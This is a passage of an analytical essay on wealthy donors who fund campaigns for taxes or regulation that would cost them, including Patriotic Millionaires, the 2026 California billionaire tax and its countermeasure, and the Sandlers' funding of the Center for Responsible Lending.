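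After 12 years of this, Payne told NPR, "We hit a wall." The group turned to working-class voters, starting in Whiteville, North Carolina, a town of fewer than 5,000 people. Michigan Public's *These millionaires want to tax the rich, and they're lobbying working-class voters* describes the meetings, which offered dinner, door prizes and $50. Payne showed charts of wages lagging behind productivity and introduced Pierre Hollis, a member who had made his fortune in stocks. Before the meeting, Hollis told NPR that what very wealthy people get away with is obscene, and cited himself as an example. Later, residents practiced talking to a lawmaker.

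The group says that all 60 people in its first Whiteville course stayed involved. Some residents told NPR that the meetings had changed their views, but people who had come back were the most likely to say so. Steve Rosenthal, a tax expert who supports educating voters, told NPR, "I have no idea what the payoff is here." The group has since taken the program to Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Common Dreams describes a paid advertising campaign in North Carolina.

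Patriotic Millionaires' rule against funding candidates has narrowed. The group promises "a strict policy of never funding candidates" on *Be a Patriotic Millionaire*, its page for prospective members. Yet the 2025 guide promotes TAXPAC, a legally separate political committee run by one of the group's vice presidents and meant to tie campaign contributions to the group's tax and wage policies. In 2026 the lobbying group endorsed about 30 candidates, listed on Patriotic Millionaires' *Take Action* page, and Patriotic Millionaires had a page to raise money for the endorsed candidates for Congress. The non-profits may still give candidates nothing, but the wider organization now helps direct money to them.

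### The 2019 wealth-tax letter

In June 2019, 18 named people and one anonymous person published a letter to all the presidential candidates. They asked for a "moderate wealth tax" on the richest 0.1% of Americans, including themselves, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Ian Simmons and Liesel Pritzker Simmons, a couple who run an investment organization, had recruited the others, according to Salon (2019). The list in Tax Journal includes Soros, the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes and the filmmaker Abigail Disney. At least seven of the 18 were heirs or children of very rich people.

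The signers cited a tax proposed by Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was then running for president. Each year, it would take 2% of wealth above $50 million and another 1% of wealth above $1 billion. Someone with $100 million would owe $1 million a year, and someone with $1 billion would owe $19 million. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted the signers' acknowledgment that the tax was not in their interest "if our interests are quite narrowly understood".

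Two other billionaires, Bernard Marcus and John Catsimatidis, replied that higher rates would make the US economy less competitive and so hurt everyone. The signers' willingness to pay does not settle this dispute about the effects of taxes.

Pritzker Simmons told Fin24 (2019) that the organizers wanted to start a debate among the candidates. Two of Warren's Democratic rivals, Pete Buttigieg and Beto O'Rourke, already supported a wealth tax, so the letter did not bring about their support. Neither house of Congress has passed a wealth tax since.

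### Marlene Engelhorn and the letters to Davos

In Europe the most prominent campaigner is Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress descended from the founder of the German chemical company BASF. In 2021 she helped start taxmenow, a group of wealthy people in German-speaking countries who call for higher taxes on wealth. Austria had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008, so Engelhorn owed none on the fortune she inherited from her grandmother.

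In 2024 Engelhorn gave away €25 million of her fortune and let a council of 50 Austrian residents divide it among 77 organizations of their choosing. The gift was several times the yearly income of Patriotic Millionaires. It is strong evidence that she meant what she said about her own money, but it did not require other rich people to give up theirs, and Austria has not brought back the tax.

Campaigners from several countries have also written to the political and business leaders who meet each January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. More than 250 rich people signed the 2024 letter, *Proud to Pay More*. Patriotic Millionaires counted 1,245 media reports about it in 69 countries. The group had been working with the charity Oxfam on international publicity since 2021 and now has sister chapters in Britain and Canada. The group also says that its chair, Morris Pearl, worked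 with Brazil's president while Brazil led the G20 group of large economies, and that Brazil agreed to explore a minimum tax on the world's 3,000 billionaires, though no country has to charge one.

### What the members would pay

Patriotic Millionaires has endorsed several tax bills, most of which would not tax its least wealthy members. A member with $5 million in assets and an income of $200,000 would owe nothing under Warren's wealth tax, a proposed minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million, or a surtax on incomes over $1 million. But the group also supports lowering the estate tax threshold to $3.5 million, which could cost that member's heirs a good deal.

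Nearly all the members' sacrifice so far has been their dues. Richer members would owe much more under a wealth tax, but their dues barely raise its chances of passing. Kang estimates that, for energy bills, raising a bill's chances by one percentage point costs at least $2.5 million. At that rate, a $10,000 contribution would raise the chances of a wealth tax by about 0.004 points. A member with $100 million would owe $1 million a year if the tax passed, so the contribution adds about $40 a year to their expected tax bill.

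Most of the group's best-known members no longer run the business that made them or their families rich. Pearl left the investment company BlackRock in 2014, Disney is an heir, and Collins gave away his inheritance when he was young. In September 2026, Patriotic Millionaires' *Meet the Millionaires* featured six people and described only one as a current chief executive, Scott Ellis, who runs the education company MasteryTrack. Featured members may not be typical, however. The 2025 guide names the heads of a fabric company and a relocation company among the larger donors.

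A few members have come closer to opposing their own industry. Managers of private investment funds receive part of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest, which the federal government taxes at the lower rate for investment gains. The venture capitalist Alan Patricof wrote a New York Times article titled "Close My Loophole". The media investor Leo Hindery lobbied New York legislators alongside Pearl for a state bill to tax carried interest more heavily. These men wanted a rule aimed specifically at finance, so their efforts are better evidence about donors who support regulating their own industry than a campaign to tax every millionaire.

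### Results in Congress

| Measure | What the campaigners wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bush tax cuts for incomes over $1 million | Let them expire | Extended in 2010; top rate rose in 2013 |
| Carried interest | Tax it like wages | Lower rate remains |
| 2017 tax cuts | Defeat them | Passed |
| Higher minimum wage, 2021 | Pass it | Failed in the Senate |
| Wealth tax, from 2019 | Pass it | Not passed |
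| 2025 tax law | Defeat it | Passed |
| Working Americans' Tax Cut Act, 2026 | Pass it | Introduced in March; not passed |

The 2013 rise in the top rate was the group's clearest success on federal taxes, though it owed much to others. Obama had campaigned for it, and the rate would have risen even if Congress had done nothing. Members also stood beside Obama in 2014 when he signed an order raising the minimum wage for federal contractors, but their presence does not show that they caused the order.

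The 2025 law was a particularly bad defeat. The Bulwark's *The Patriotic Rich* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the House version would cost the poorest tenth of Americans about $1,600 a year and give the richest tenth about $12,000. In its older brochure, Patriotic Millionaires aimed to make its principles "the dominant governing framework in America" by 2026, a goal it has plainly missed.

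Patriotic Millionaires got its own bill into Congress in March 2026, when Senators Chris Van Hollen and Mark Kelly and Representative Don Beyer introduced the Working Americans' Tax Cut Act. *A Closer Look*, the group's open letter to Amazon's founder, explains that single adults would pay no federal income tax on roughly their first $46,000, and that a surtax on incomes over $1 million would replace the lost revenue.

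Even some Democrats would not support any tax increase, according to the 2025 guide, which suggests discussing whether to introduce the bill without the surtax. That would have left a popular tax cut but removed the tax that members of Patriotic Millionaires would pay. The sponsors kept the surtax, and the group was still promoting the bill in October.

### Why not just send the Treasury a check?

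Critics point out that anyone who wants to pay more tax can already do so, because the US Treasury accepts voluntary payments. In *‘Patriotic Millionaires’ Say ‘Tax Me More’*, a New York Sun columnist describes asking members at a press conference whether they would voluntarily pay rates as high as 90%. Nobody raised a hand. Robert Tracinski made a harsher version of the objection to the 2001 petition, writing that the signers really wanted to dispose of other people's money. His essay is recommended in *The Real Reason Why Mega-Billionaires Support the Death Tax* (Beach, 2001).

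Campaigners reply that one person's payment cannot do what a tax on all rich people would do. Paying alone is worthwhile for a supporter only if they value the public benefit from their own payment at more than the tax, while the law is worthwhile if they value the benefit from everyone's payments at more than their own tax. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $1 million, and a supporter values the benefit from each payment at $5,000. A supporter who pays alone gives up $1 million for a benefit they value at $5,000. Under the law, they pay the same $1 million, but the combined payments bring benefits they value at $5 million. Wanting the law while refusing to pay alone is therefore consistent.

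The reply is strongest when the aim is to limit rich people's political power. If only the supporters of higher taxes paid extra, their opponents would keep their money and have relatively more influence. The reply also fits the self-interested reasons many members of Patriotic Millionaires give. The group's *America 250* (2025) says its members act "not out of guilt or obligation" but because a strong middle class serves their own interests. Pearl says he is "just greedy for a different kind of country".

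This argument works less well for someone who thinks the government would make better use of their next million dollars than they would. For that person, *b* is greater than *T*, and they have no reason to wait for a law. Disney has said that she can meet her responsibility to future generations only if lawmakers tax her more. Taken literally, that is wrong, since she could pay for some public benefits now, though not everything a general tax would fund.

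Tracinski's separate complaint about coercion would apply even if every supporter of the tax had already paid voluntarily. Every tax takes money from some people who voted against it, so his complaint is about whether the tax is justified. A state's tax law also has limited reach, because people can move away. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hurried to leave California before the deadline in a proposed state tax on billionaires, according to Fortune (2026). The possibility of such moves is one reason for campaigners to prefer national and international taxes.

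An AI company may similarly want a law that makes every developer slow down, yet refuse to slow down alone. Its excuse is better than the millionaire's in one way, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals who would carry on with the same dangerous work, whereas a millionaire who overpays the Treasury does not make other millionaires richer.

The company's support for a rule is also easier to fake. It can ask for a law in general and then lobby against each actual bill, or it can favor a version that mostly burdens its competitors. Support for a wealth tax is harder to fake in these ways, because a supporter with $100 million can work out in advance how much they would owe. The company and the millionaire could both make their offers more credible by signing a contract that takes effect only when enough others have signed, although companies would need to check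 that it did not break competition law.

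## Three ballot measures that divided the rich

Donations to ballot measure campaigns are better evidence of support for a tax than signatures on open letters. States and cities publish the names of large donors on both sides, so anyone can compare what people gave with what the tax would have cost them. Three measures on the US West Coast divided people with similar fortunes, including some who had made their money at the same company. Washington State voted on an income tax for high earners in 2010, San Francisco on a tax on large companies in 2018, and California on a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth in November 2026. None of these taxes singled out the industry that had made a donor rich, and neither do the taxes that Patriotic Millionaires supports.

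### Washington's income tax on high earners, 2010

Washington had no personal income tax. Its voters approved one in 1932, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down the next year, and voters had rejected income taxes five times, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Income Tax, Initiative 1098 (2010)*. William Gates Sr., who had defended the federal estate tax in 2001, proposed Initiative 1098 to create an income tax.

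Under Washington's Initiative 1098, couples would have paid 5% on income between $400,000 and $1 million, and 9% on anything above that. The thresholds for single people would have been half as high. A couple with an income of $10 million would have owed $840,000 a year. According to the Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 1098* (2010), the initiative would also have cut the state property tax by 20% and given small businesses a larger tax credit. The rest of the money would have gone to education and health. State officials expected the tax to raise more than $2 billion a year from fewer than 40,000 households, according to HeraldNet's *Wealthy clash over I-1098*.

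Gates gave $500,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Washington state wrestles with tax-the-rich ballot measure* (2010) describes a television advertisement in which giggling children dropped him into a tank of water. The venture capitalist Nick Hanauer gave $250,000, and Gates's son Bill, then the richest man in America, also contributed. But labor unions paid for most of the campaign. Branches of the Service Employees International Union alone gave more than $1.7 million of the first $4.3 million.

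Several of the best-known opponents had also made their money at Microsoft. Steve Ballmer, its chief executive, had given $425,000 by late October, more than any other opponent, according to The Stranger (2010). Charles Simonyi, another software billionaire, also gave money, and Taxgirl, a tax writer's blog, lists Microsoft's other co-founder, Paul Allen, among the opponents. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave $100,000, and members of the Nordstrom retail family contributed too.

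Ballmer's $425,000 gift was almost certainly smaller than one year's tax. A couple would have owed that much on an income of about $5.4 million, which Ballmer could have earned with a return of only 0.04% on his $13.1 billion fortune. Gates Sr., who gave $500,000 to support the tax, would have owed it too, but he and his wife would have needed an income of about $6.2 million to owe as much as he gave. He was a retired lawyer and probably earned less, so his gift was probably larger than a year's tax.

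Microsoft took no position as a company, but a spokeswoman told the Associated Press that some senior executives worried about the tax's effect on attracting "top tech talent", according to The Skanner (2010). Executives who believed this had a business reason to oppose the tax besides their own tax bills, and the size of a donation doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

Late in the race, supporters had raised more than $5.7 million and opponents about $4.5 million, according to MyNorthwest's *Taxing the rich now, taxing you later?*. The measure still lost, 64.15% to 35.85% (Washington Secretary of State, *November 02, 2010 General Election Results*, 2010). Only about 1% of taxpayers would have owed the tax, so nearly all the "no" votes came from people who would not have paid it. Some of them feared that the state would later extend it to lower incomes.

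### San Francisco's tax on large companies, 2018

Eight years later, Marc Benioff gave money to the campaign for Proposition C, a San Francisco measure to tax his own company. Benioff founded and led Salesforce, which sells software to businesses and was the city's largest private employer. The Ringer's *How Election Day Turned Homelessness in San Francisco Into a Referendum* (2018) calls him the campaign's "unlikely figurehead."

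The proposition taxed about 400 businesses to pay for services for homeless people. Most would pay between 0.175% and 0.69% of their receipts in the city above $50 million. Some companies with more than $1 billion in receipts and 1,000 employees would instead pay 1.5% of their payroll in the city. The city expected the tax to raise $250 million to $300 million a year (Laursen, *San Francisco Voters Back ‘Robin Hood’ Tax On Business*, 2018). Half the money would go to housing and a quarter to helping people with mental illness or addiction (Los Angeles Times, *San Francisco voters appear on verge of adopting contentious homeless tax measure*, 2018).

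Three weeks before the vote, Reints (2018) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Lashes Out at San Francisco Billionaires* that Salesforce stood to pay up to $10 million a year. By then Benioff had pledged $2 million of his own money. CityLab (2018) found that he and Salesforce together had given more than $5 million by October 20, more than all the opponents had spent. Donnelly (2018), a blogger, later put their total at almost $8 million.

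Their gifts to the campaign came to less than Salesforce's highest estimated bill for one year of the tax. Over ten years, the company could expect to pay up to $100 million.

The tax fell on the company, so Salesforce's other shareholders would bear most of that cost. Benioff owned far less than a fifth of Salesforce, so his share of a $10 million annual tax bill would have been well below the $2 million he personally pledged. Other shareholders also bore most of the cost of Salesforce's gifts.

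Other technology companies paid to defeat the measure. Truthdig's *Twitter, Visa and Lyft Spend Against San Francisco Homelessness Measure* lists these contributions:

| Opponent | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Stripe | About $420,000 |
| Visa | $225,000 |
| Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Twitter and Square | $125,000 |
| Lyft | $100,000 |
| Square | $50,000 |

Stripe, Visa and Square all handle payments. A tax on receipts is charged regardless of profit, so it can take a much larger share of profit from a company that keeps little of each dollar it receives than from a software company with high margins. The rates varied by type of business, which may have reduced this difference. Still, the tax may have cost Benioff's company and his opponents' companies quite different shares of their profits, and the dispute may have been partly about the tax's design. Mayor London Breed, who had no company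 to protect, also opposed it.

Salesforce did not mainly compete with these companies, so there is little sign that Benioff wanted to raise rivals' costs. As the city's largest private employer, Salesforce does gain if fewer people sleep on the streets around its offices, and Benioff attracted national attention by telling The Guardian that the area's billionaires were "hoarding" their money. It is hard to put a dollar value on either benefit. A simpler reason to fund the campaign is that it could add more to spending on homelessness than giving the same $8 million to shelters. If the gifts raised the measure's chances of passing by just 3 percentage points, they would add about $9 million to expected spending in the first year and roughly as much every year after.

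Proposition C passed with 60% of the vote.

### California's tax on billionaires, 2026

Proposition 40 would have raised far more money from far fewer people by taking 5% of the net worth of anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed it to replace federal health funding that the state was about to lose. About 90% of the money would have gone to healthcare and the rest to education and food assistance.

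The union expected to raise $100 billion, while the state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated "tens of billions". *California Billionaires*, by Boll, Saez and Zucman, estimates that the state's billionaires were worth over $2 trillion after their wealth grew 144% between 2023 and 2025, and attributes that growth to the AI boom. A 5% tax on $2 trillion would raise $100 billion if nobody left the state or avoided the tax. The paper also estimates that California's billionaires pay the state $3.2 billion a year in income tax, so a one-time charge of $100 billion would have equaled about 31 years of those payments.

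Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. Opponents had spent $378.4 million, including money for two rival measures, while supporters had raised $33.5 million (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*).

Most of the opposing money went through a committee called Building a Better California. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt started it in January 2026, and Brin gave it about $102 million. By June it had raised more than $118 million from fewer than a dozen donors, according to Fortune (2026). The exact total is uncertain. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) says the committee raised more than $333 million, but lists from the state's campaign-finance regulator, the FPPC (2026), show that it gave almost $377 million to the campaigns against the tax and for the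 two rival measures.

The venture capitalist John Doerr and Brin are the committee's two top donors. Doerr gave $7.5 million in August alone, according to *California billionaire tax brawl kicks into high gear* (Pho, 2026). Chris Larsen, who chairs the cryptocurrency company Ripple, added $10 million that month and gave $5 million to a separate committee, a gift that Ripple matched. Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison also contributed. The investor Peter Thiel gave $3 million to the political arm of a business association in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Tech billionaires pour $120M into killing California's wealth tax*.

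Most of the state's billionaires took no prominent part. Common Dreams' *These 22 California Billionaires Don't Want to Pay Their Fair Share* (2026) describes a report that found 22 active opponents among more than 200 billionaires, including people who spoke out as well as those who donated.

On the other side, the regulator's list of top donors includes no known billionaire. The union supplied about 98% of the $32.4 million on that list. Seven individuals gave the following sums:

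| Individual donor for Proposition 40 | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Saikat Chakrabarti | $201,000 |
| Ross Boucher | $200,000 |
| Hillary Perkins | $100,000 |
| Alan S. Davis | $25,000 |
| John O'Farrell | $25,000 |
| James M. Stone | $25,000 |
| Nicole Pesco | $10,000 |

Together they gave $586,000, about 0.5% of Brin's contribution. Chakrabarti was an early engineer at Stripe, so people enriched by the same company again funded opposite sides. Collison faced the tax, but Chakrabarti was not known to be rich enough to owe it. The regulator's lists for this side account for $33.4 million of the $33.5 million that supporters reportedly raised, so an unlisted billionaire is unlikely to have made a large gift. Patriotic Millionaires endorsed the proposition after the economist Gabriel Zucman asked the group's chair for support.

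A few billionaires said they could live with the tax but did not fund the campaign for it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg Television in January 2026 that he was fine with it. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who faced a bill of roughly $10 billion, said he would stay in California for eight years. He also arranged for Meta to help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake.

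Others prepared to leave, and Fortune (2026) counted six billionaires who had left by March. It estimated that their departure could remove a quarter of the expected revenue. Brin and his Google co-founder Larry Page were by far the richest of the six. The group also included Thiel, Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick and the car-loan lender Don Hankey. Fortune put Page's tax bill at $13 billion and the combined bill for Thiel, Kalanick and Hankey at $1.775 billion.

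A move after January 1 would not have avoided the tax. Page's family office incorporated in Delaware in December 2025. In *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million*, Rogelberg reported that Brin now lists Nevada as his residence but estimated that Brin could still owe about $13 billion. The state might have disputed whether a billionaire had really moved in time, so a donor who had moved still had reason to fight the tax.

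Opponents also made arguments that did not depend on how much tax they would owe. Governor Gavin Newsom said a single-state tax would drive out the people who pay much of the state's income tax, and he supported a national minimum tax on billionaires instead. In June the union offered to settle for a 2% tax, but the governor's office said this did not change his position. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association opposed the proposition, partly because of how it would divide the money. Brin compared the tax to the socialism his family had fled in the Soviet Union in 1979.

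### Proposition 42, the measure against wealth taxes

The billionaires also paid for a measure that could have blocked the tax even if voters approved it. Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, which means anything people own other than real estate, including shares and patents. It also bans new state taxes that apply retroactively because of something a taxpayer did, or a status they had, before the tax took effect. Both bans cover new taxes from January 1, 2026 onward.

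Proposition 42's ban on new personal property taxes would have covered Proposition 40 because most billionaires' wealth is in shares, and its ban on retroactive taxes would have covered it because the tax depended on where people had lived ten months before the vote. According to the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, if both measures passed and Proposition 42 received more "yes" votes, it would void Proposition 40. The tax's supporters therefore had to win their own vote and also either defeat Proposition 42 or get more "yes" votes than it did.

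Building a Better California supplied $159.2 million of the $159.4 million in top contributions for Proposition 42. In public, however, unions for firefighters and police officers promoted the measure as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Proposition 42's wording does protect retirement accounts, but Proposition 40 would have taxed only billionaires.

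The committee put another $59 million into Proposition 41, which would have required audits of programs funded by certain new taxes. Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the countermeasures led the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures earlier in the year. It then had little left to answer the opponents' advertising. Although voters rejected Proposition 41, the countermeasures may therefore have helped defeat the tax.

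Proposition 42 passed narrowly. It had 54% of the vote in the first large count, but its lead shrank as officials counted later ballots. When the Associated Press said on November 13 that the measure was set to pass, it led by 2.6 points, or roughly 51.3% to 48.7%, with about 96% of votes counted. If the tax had won with 50.5% and about as many people had voted on both measures, Proposition 42 would still have canceled it.

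The union had already promised to try again in 2028, Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. It can still propose another constitutional amendment, but that amendment would have to undo the ban as well as create the tax. State legislators are more constrained because an ordinary law can't override the constitution, so Democrats who disliked Proposition 40's design but wanted some tax on wealth can no longer simply pass a better version.

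### How the gifts compare with the tax bills

Opponents spent fairly similar amounts per dollar of tax they faced, while supporters' spending varied enormously. The comparison below uses one year of revenue for the two yearly taxes and the union's estimate for the one-time tax. The Proposition C figures cover only two supporters, Benioff and Salesforce, and the five opponents listed earlier.

| Measure | Expected tax | Spent against, per $1,000 of tax | Spent for, per $1,000 of tax |
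|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative 1098 | $2 billion a year | $2.30 | $2.90 |
| Proposition C | $300 million a year | $3.10 | $27 |
| Proposition 40 | $100 billion once | $3.80 | $0.30 |

It is partly a coincidence that the opponents spent similar amounts per dollar of tax. Initiative 1098 and Proposition C would have kept collecting money, and over ten years their opponents' spending comes to about 20 or 30 cents per $1,000 of tax. By that measure, California's billionaires spent more than ten times as much as the earlier opponents. Their $378.4 million was still less than half a cent per dollar of the tax they hoped to avoid.

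Brin's gift is easy to explain as an investment. He spent $102 million and faced a possible tax bill of $13 billion, so the gift paid for itself if it reduced the tax's chances of passing by 0.8 percentage points. If his move to Nevada left only a one-in-ten chance that he would owe the money, the gift had to reduce those chances by about 8 points. Few donors could expect to have that much effect, but Brin perhaps could, because he paid for more than a quarter of a campaign that outspent its opponents by more than ten to one.

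Opponents' expected tax bills do not always explain whether they gave or how much. Page's bill would have been as large as Brin's, and Page also gave to the opposition, but he is not listed among the committee's top donors. Zuckerberg arranged to pay. When one very rich opponent funds a campaign, the others benefit without contributing, so those with the largest bills may have the most reason to give and still not do so.

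Proposition 3, on the same ballot, extended an existing tax on high incomes, and no committee against it raised enough to reach the regulator's $1 million reporting threshold. Voters approved the high-income tax while rejecting the billionaire tax, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). Rich Californians had been paying the existing tax for years, and extending it did not threaten them with a sudden bill for 5% of their wealth.

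Supporters were not giving to avoid a tax, so the size of their own tax bill is a poor guide to how much they gave. Gates Sr. gave more than Ballmer despite having a much smaller fortune. Chakrabarti gave $201,000 toward a tax he probably would not have owed. A supporter's benefit depends on how much they value the schools, clinics or shelters the tax would fund.

That makes the lack of billionaire donors for Proposition 40 harder to explain. It would raise $100 billion, far more than Proposition C's $300 million a year, and one person's gift would have added little to that person's own expected bill. Suppose someone worth $10 billion, who would owe $500 million if the tax passed, gave $1 million and raised its chances by 0.05 percentage points. Their expected tax would rise by $250,000, a quarter of the gift. Some billionaires may have shared Newsom's view that only a national tax would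 work. Others may have been reluctant to help impose a huge bill on friends and business partners, or may simply have preferred to keep their money.

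## The Sandlers, a mortgage fortune behind lending rules

Unlike the donors to the West Coast tax campaigns, Herbert and Marion Sandler paid for a campaign aimed specifically at their own industry, mortgage lending, while they still ran one of its largest companies. In 1963 they bought Golden West, a small savings and loan company in Oakland, California, for $3.8 million. By January 2006 its bank, World Savings, had $125 billion in assets.

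The campaign grew out of a smaller one in North Carolina. Martin Eakes, whose non-profit Self-Help lends to poor people, had helped win a state law against abusive mortgages. Moss and Fabrikant (2008) report in the New York Times investigation *Once Trusted Mortgage Pioneers, Now Scrutinized* that Herbert Sandler asked Eakes what it would take to do the same nationally. In 2002 the couple helped Eakes set up the Center for Responsible Lending, which does research and presses for laws against predatory lending.

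Predatory lending usually means misleading borrowers about the cost of a loan, or lending to people the lender has good reason to think can't repay. Many of the loans the Center attacked went to subprime borrowers, who pay higher interest because lenders consider them risky. A typical subprime mortgage of the early 2000s was the "2/28", which had a low fixed rate for two years and then a much higher variable rate for 28. Some lenders added a prepayment penalty, a fee for paying off the loan early, which made it expensive to switch to a better loan.

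### A mortgage whose balance grows

Golden West's main product was an adjustable-rate mortgage that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. The industry called it an option ARM, and Golden West sold it as "Pick-a-Pay". Borrowers could pay enough to reduce the debt, or pay a minimum that might not cover the interest. The lender added any unpaid interest to the debt, which is called negative amortization.

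Suppose someone borrows $300,000 for 30 years at 7%. The first month's interest is $1,750. If the lender calculates the minimum payment as though the rate were 2.85%, the borrower can pay $1,241, and the lender adds the other $509 of interest to the debt. After a year of minimum payments, the borrower has paid about $14,900 and owes about $306,300.

The minimum payment rises each year, by up to 7.5% at Golden West. Eventually the lender recasts the loan, setting a new payment high enough to clear the debt in the time left. Golden West's *Differences Among ARMs* compares the company's terms with those of lenders that made option ARMs to sell to investors. Golden West recast a loan after ten years, or earlier if the balance reached 125% of the original. The other lenders recast after five years, or earlier if the balance reached 110%.

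Here is how the $300,000 loan would develop under different terms if the interest rate stayed at 7%, the borrower always paid the minimum, and the minimum rose by 7.5% a year:

| Lender and rate used to set the minimum | First payment | Highest balance | Time until recast | Payment before and after recast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden West, 2.85% | $1,241 | $324,000 | 10 years | $2,379 to $2,415 |
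| Golden West, 1.5% | $1,035 | $360,000 | 10 years | $1,985 to $2,789 |
| Competitor, 1% | $965 | $331,000 | 3 years 3 months | $1,199 to $2,282 |

The competitor's borrower faces a sudden 90% increase in payments, while the recast barely changes payments for Golden West's borrower at 2.85%. But Golden West cut its rate to 1.5% in 2006, after agreeing to be sold and while the Sandlers were still in charge. A borrower on those terms could expect payments to jump about 40% in the eleventh year.

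### What the couple gave and what they owned

The Sandlers had given the Center for Responsible Lending at least $20 million by early 2010, $13.9 million of it since 2005, according to *The Irresponsible Center for Responsible Lending* (2010), a hostile profile by the conservative Capital Research Center. That leaves about $6 million for the first three years, when their fortune was still in Golden West. Their shares were worth about $2 billion just before Golden West was sold.

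Wachovia, a large bank, agreed in May 2006 to buy Golden West for $25.5 billion. The deal closed that October at $24.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Before it closed, the Sandlers gave more than $1.3 billion of their shares to their foundation. Estimates of their total proceeds run up to $2.4 billion, so they kept between $700 million and $1.1 billion, mostly in Wachovia stock. In late 2008 Herbert said the foundation had sold much of its Wachovia stock but he and Marion still held a substantial part of theirs. The sale reduced their exposure to mortgages but did not end it, and they lost money themselves when Wachovia's shares collapsed.

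Before the sale, a law that cut Golden West's value by 10% would have cost the couple about $200 million. Each percentage point that their gifts added to the law's chance of passing would have therefore cost them an expected $2 million, a large amount compared with the $6 million they had given. But they faced that cost only if the Center was asking for rules that would hurt Golden West.

### Whose loans the rules would have bound

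In December 2005, federal bank regulators proposed guidance on "nontraditional" mortgages, including option ARMs. The FDIC (2006), one of those regulators, recorded that a World Savings executive met with its acting chairman in February to discuss the proposal. On March 29, Golden West and the Center both submitted written comments.

Herbert Sandler objected to several parts of the proposal, including the regulators' view that option ARMs "were untested in a stress environment". He pointed to his bank's small losses in the recession of the early 1990s. He also wanted "greater regulatory scrutiny" of newer option-ARM lenders that held little capital and sold their loans, according to excerpts from the letter that Golden West published.

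The Center for Responsible Lending (2006) supported the proposal in general but limited its detailed comments to subprime borrowers. It wanted to stop lenders from approving people who could afford only the low introductory payment. It also wanted to ban prepayment penalties that lasted beyond the introductory period of a subprime loan.

These rules would have changed little at Golden West, if its own account is right. *Myths and Facts* (2016), a defense of the company, says that Golden West approved borrowers on their ability to make the full payment and made no subprime or 2/28 loans. The Center suggested that "subprime" could mean a loan with a higher rate or fee to cover the borrower's risk of default. Golden West charged the same rate to everyone it accepted, so none of its loans would have counted under that definition. A definition based on credit scores might have included some of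 them, since Pick-a-Pay borrowers scored well below the average for traditional loans, according to Moss and Fabrikant.

Another consumer group, the Consumer Federation of America, went further on the same day. Its *Proposed Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Products* (2006) discussed option ARMs for all borrowers and recommended that lenders check whether a borrower could afford the highest payment the loan might ever require, a stricter test than the one Golden West said it used.

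The Center existed to help poorer families, for whom subprime loans were a more urgent danger, so its focus on those loans does not necessarily mean it was protecting its donors. The proposal it supported also covered option ARMs, as did the final version, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional-Mortgage-Product Risks*.

A dispute over prepayment penalties offers better evidence of influence. World Savings charged these penalties, which Eakes hated. Herbert Sandler argued that his bank needed them to stop unethical brokers from luring its borrowers into loans with hidden fees. According to a correction The New York Times later added to its article, the Sandlers were among those who persuaded Eakes to accept some proposed state rules on prime mortgages, which are for borrowers with good credit. Those rules would have strictly limited the penalties without banning them.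 The Sandlers kept funding the Center, which continued to oppose prepayment penalties in general.

So on one issue that directly affected their bank, the couple pushed for a milder rule. Most of the Center's other mortgage proposals would have burdened Golden West's competitors more than Golden West itself. That is equally consistent with a strategy of raising rivals' costs and with a sincere belief that competitors were making dangerous loans.

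### What became law

The 2006 guidance applied only to banks, credit unions and their subsidiaries. The Center for Responsible Lending calculated that lenders outside the regulators' supervision had made 58% of subprime first mortgages in 2004. Dozens of groups, including the Center, then asked the regulators to make clear that 2/28 loans, which Golden West did not make, had to meet the same standards.

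The Center also campaigned against payday loans, which are small, very expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. It worked with the Defense Department to stop payday lending to soldiers, according to the Mott Foundation's *Community Outreach on Housing Foreclosure and Predatory Lending*. In 2006 Congress capped interest on such loans to military families at 36% a year, a limit that posed no risk to mortgage lenders.

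The largest change came in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. It also banned prepayment penalties on adjustable-rate mortgages, a rule that would have applied to Golden West's main product. The Sandlers had left the business almost four years earlier. The financial crisis did far more than any one advocacy group to get the law through Congress, though the Center had already been asking for much of it.

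Lenders may still make mortgages with growing balances, but without the legal protections they get with safer loans. American Banker's *Golden West co-founder Herb Sandler dies at 87, leaving complicated legacy* slightly overstates the change when it reports that regulators have since banned pick-a-pay loans.

Another donor to the Center, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, had a much more obvious financial interest. In 2007 he had his company give the Center $15 million for legal help to homeowners facing foreclosure, almost three times what the Sandlers' foundation gave that year. Paulson had bet heavily against subprime mortgages. His company was also lobbying for a bill that would let bankruptcy judges reduce what homeowners owed, and Business Week suggested he would profit if it passed. The company said the gift served the public.

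### The charge after the 2008 crisis

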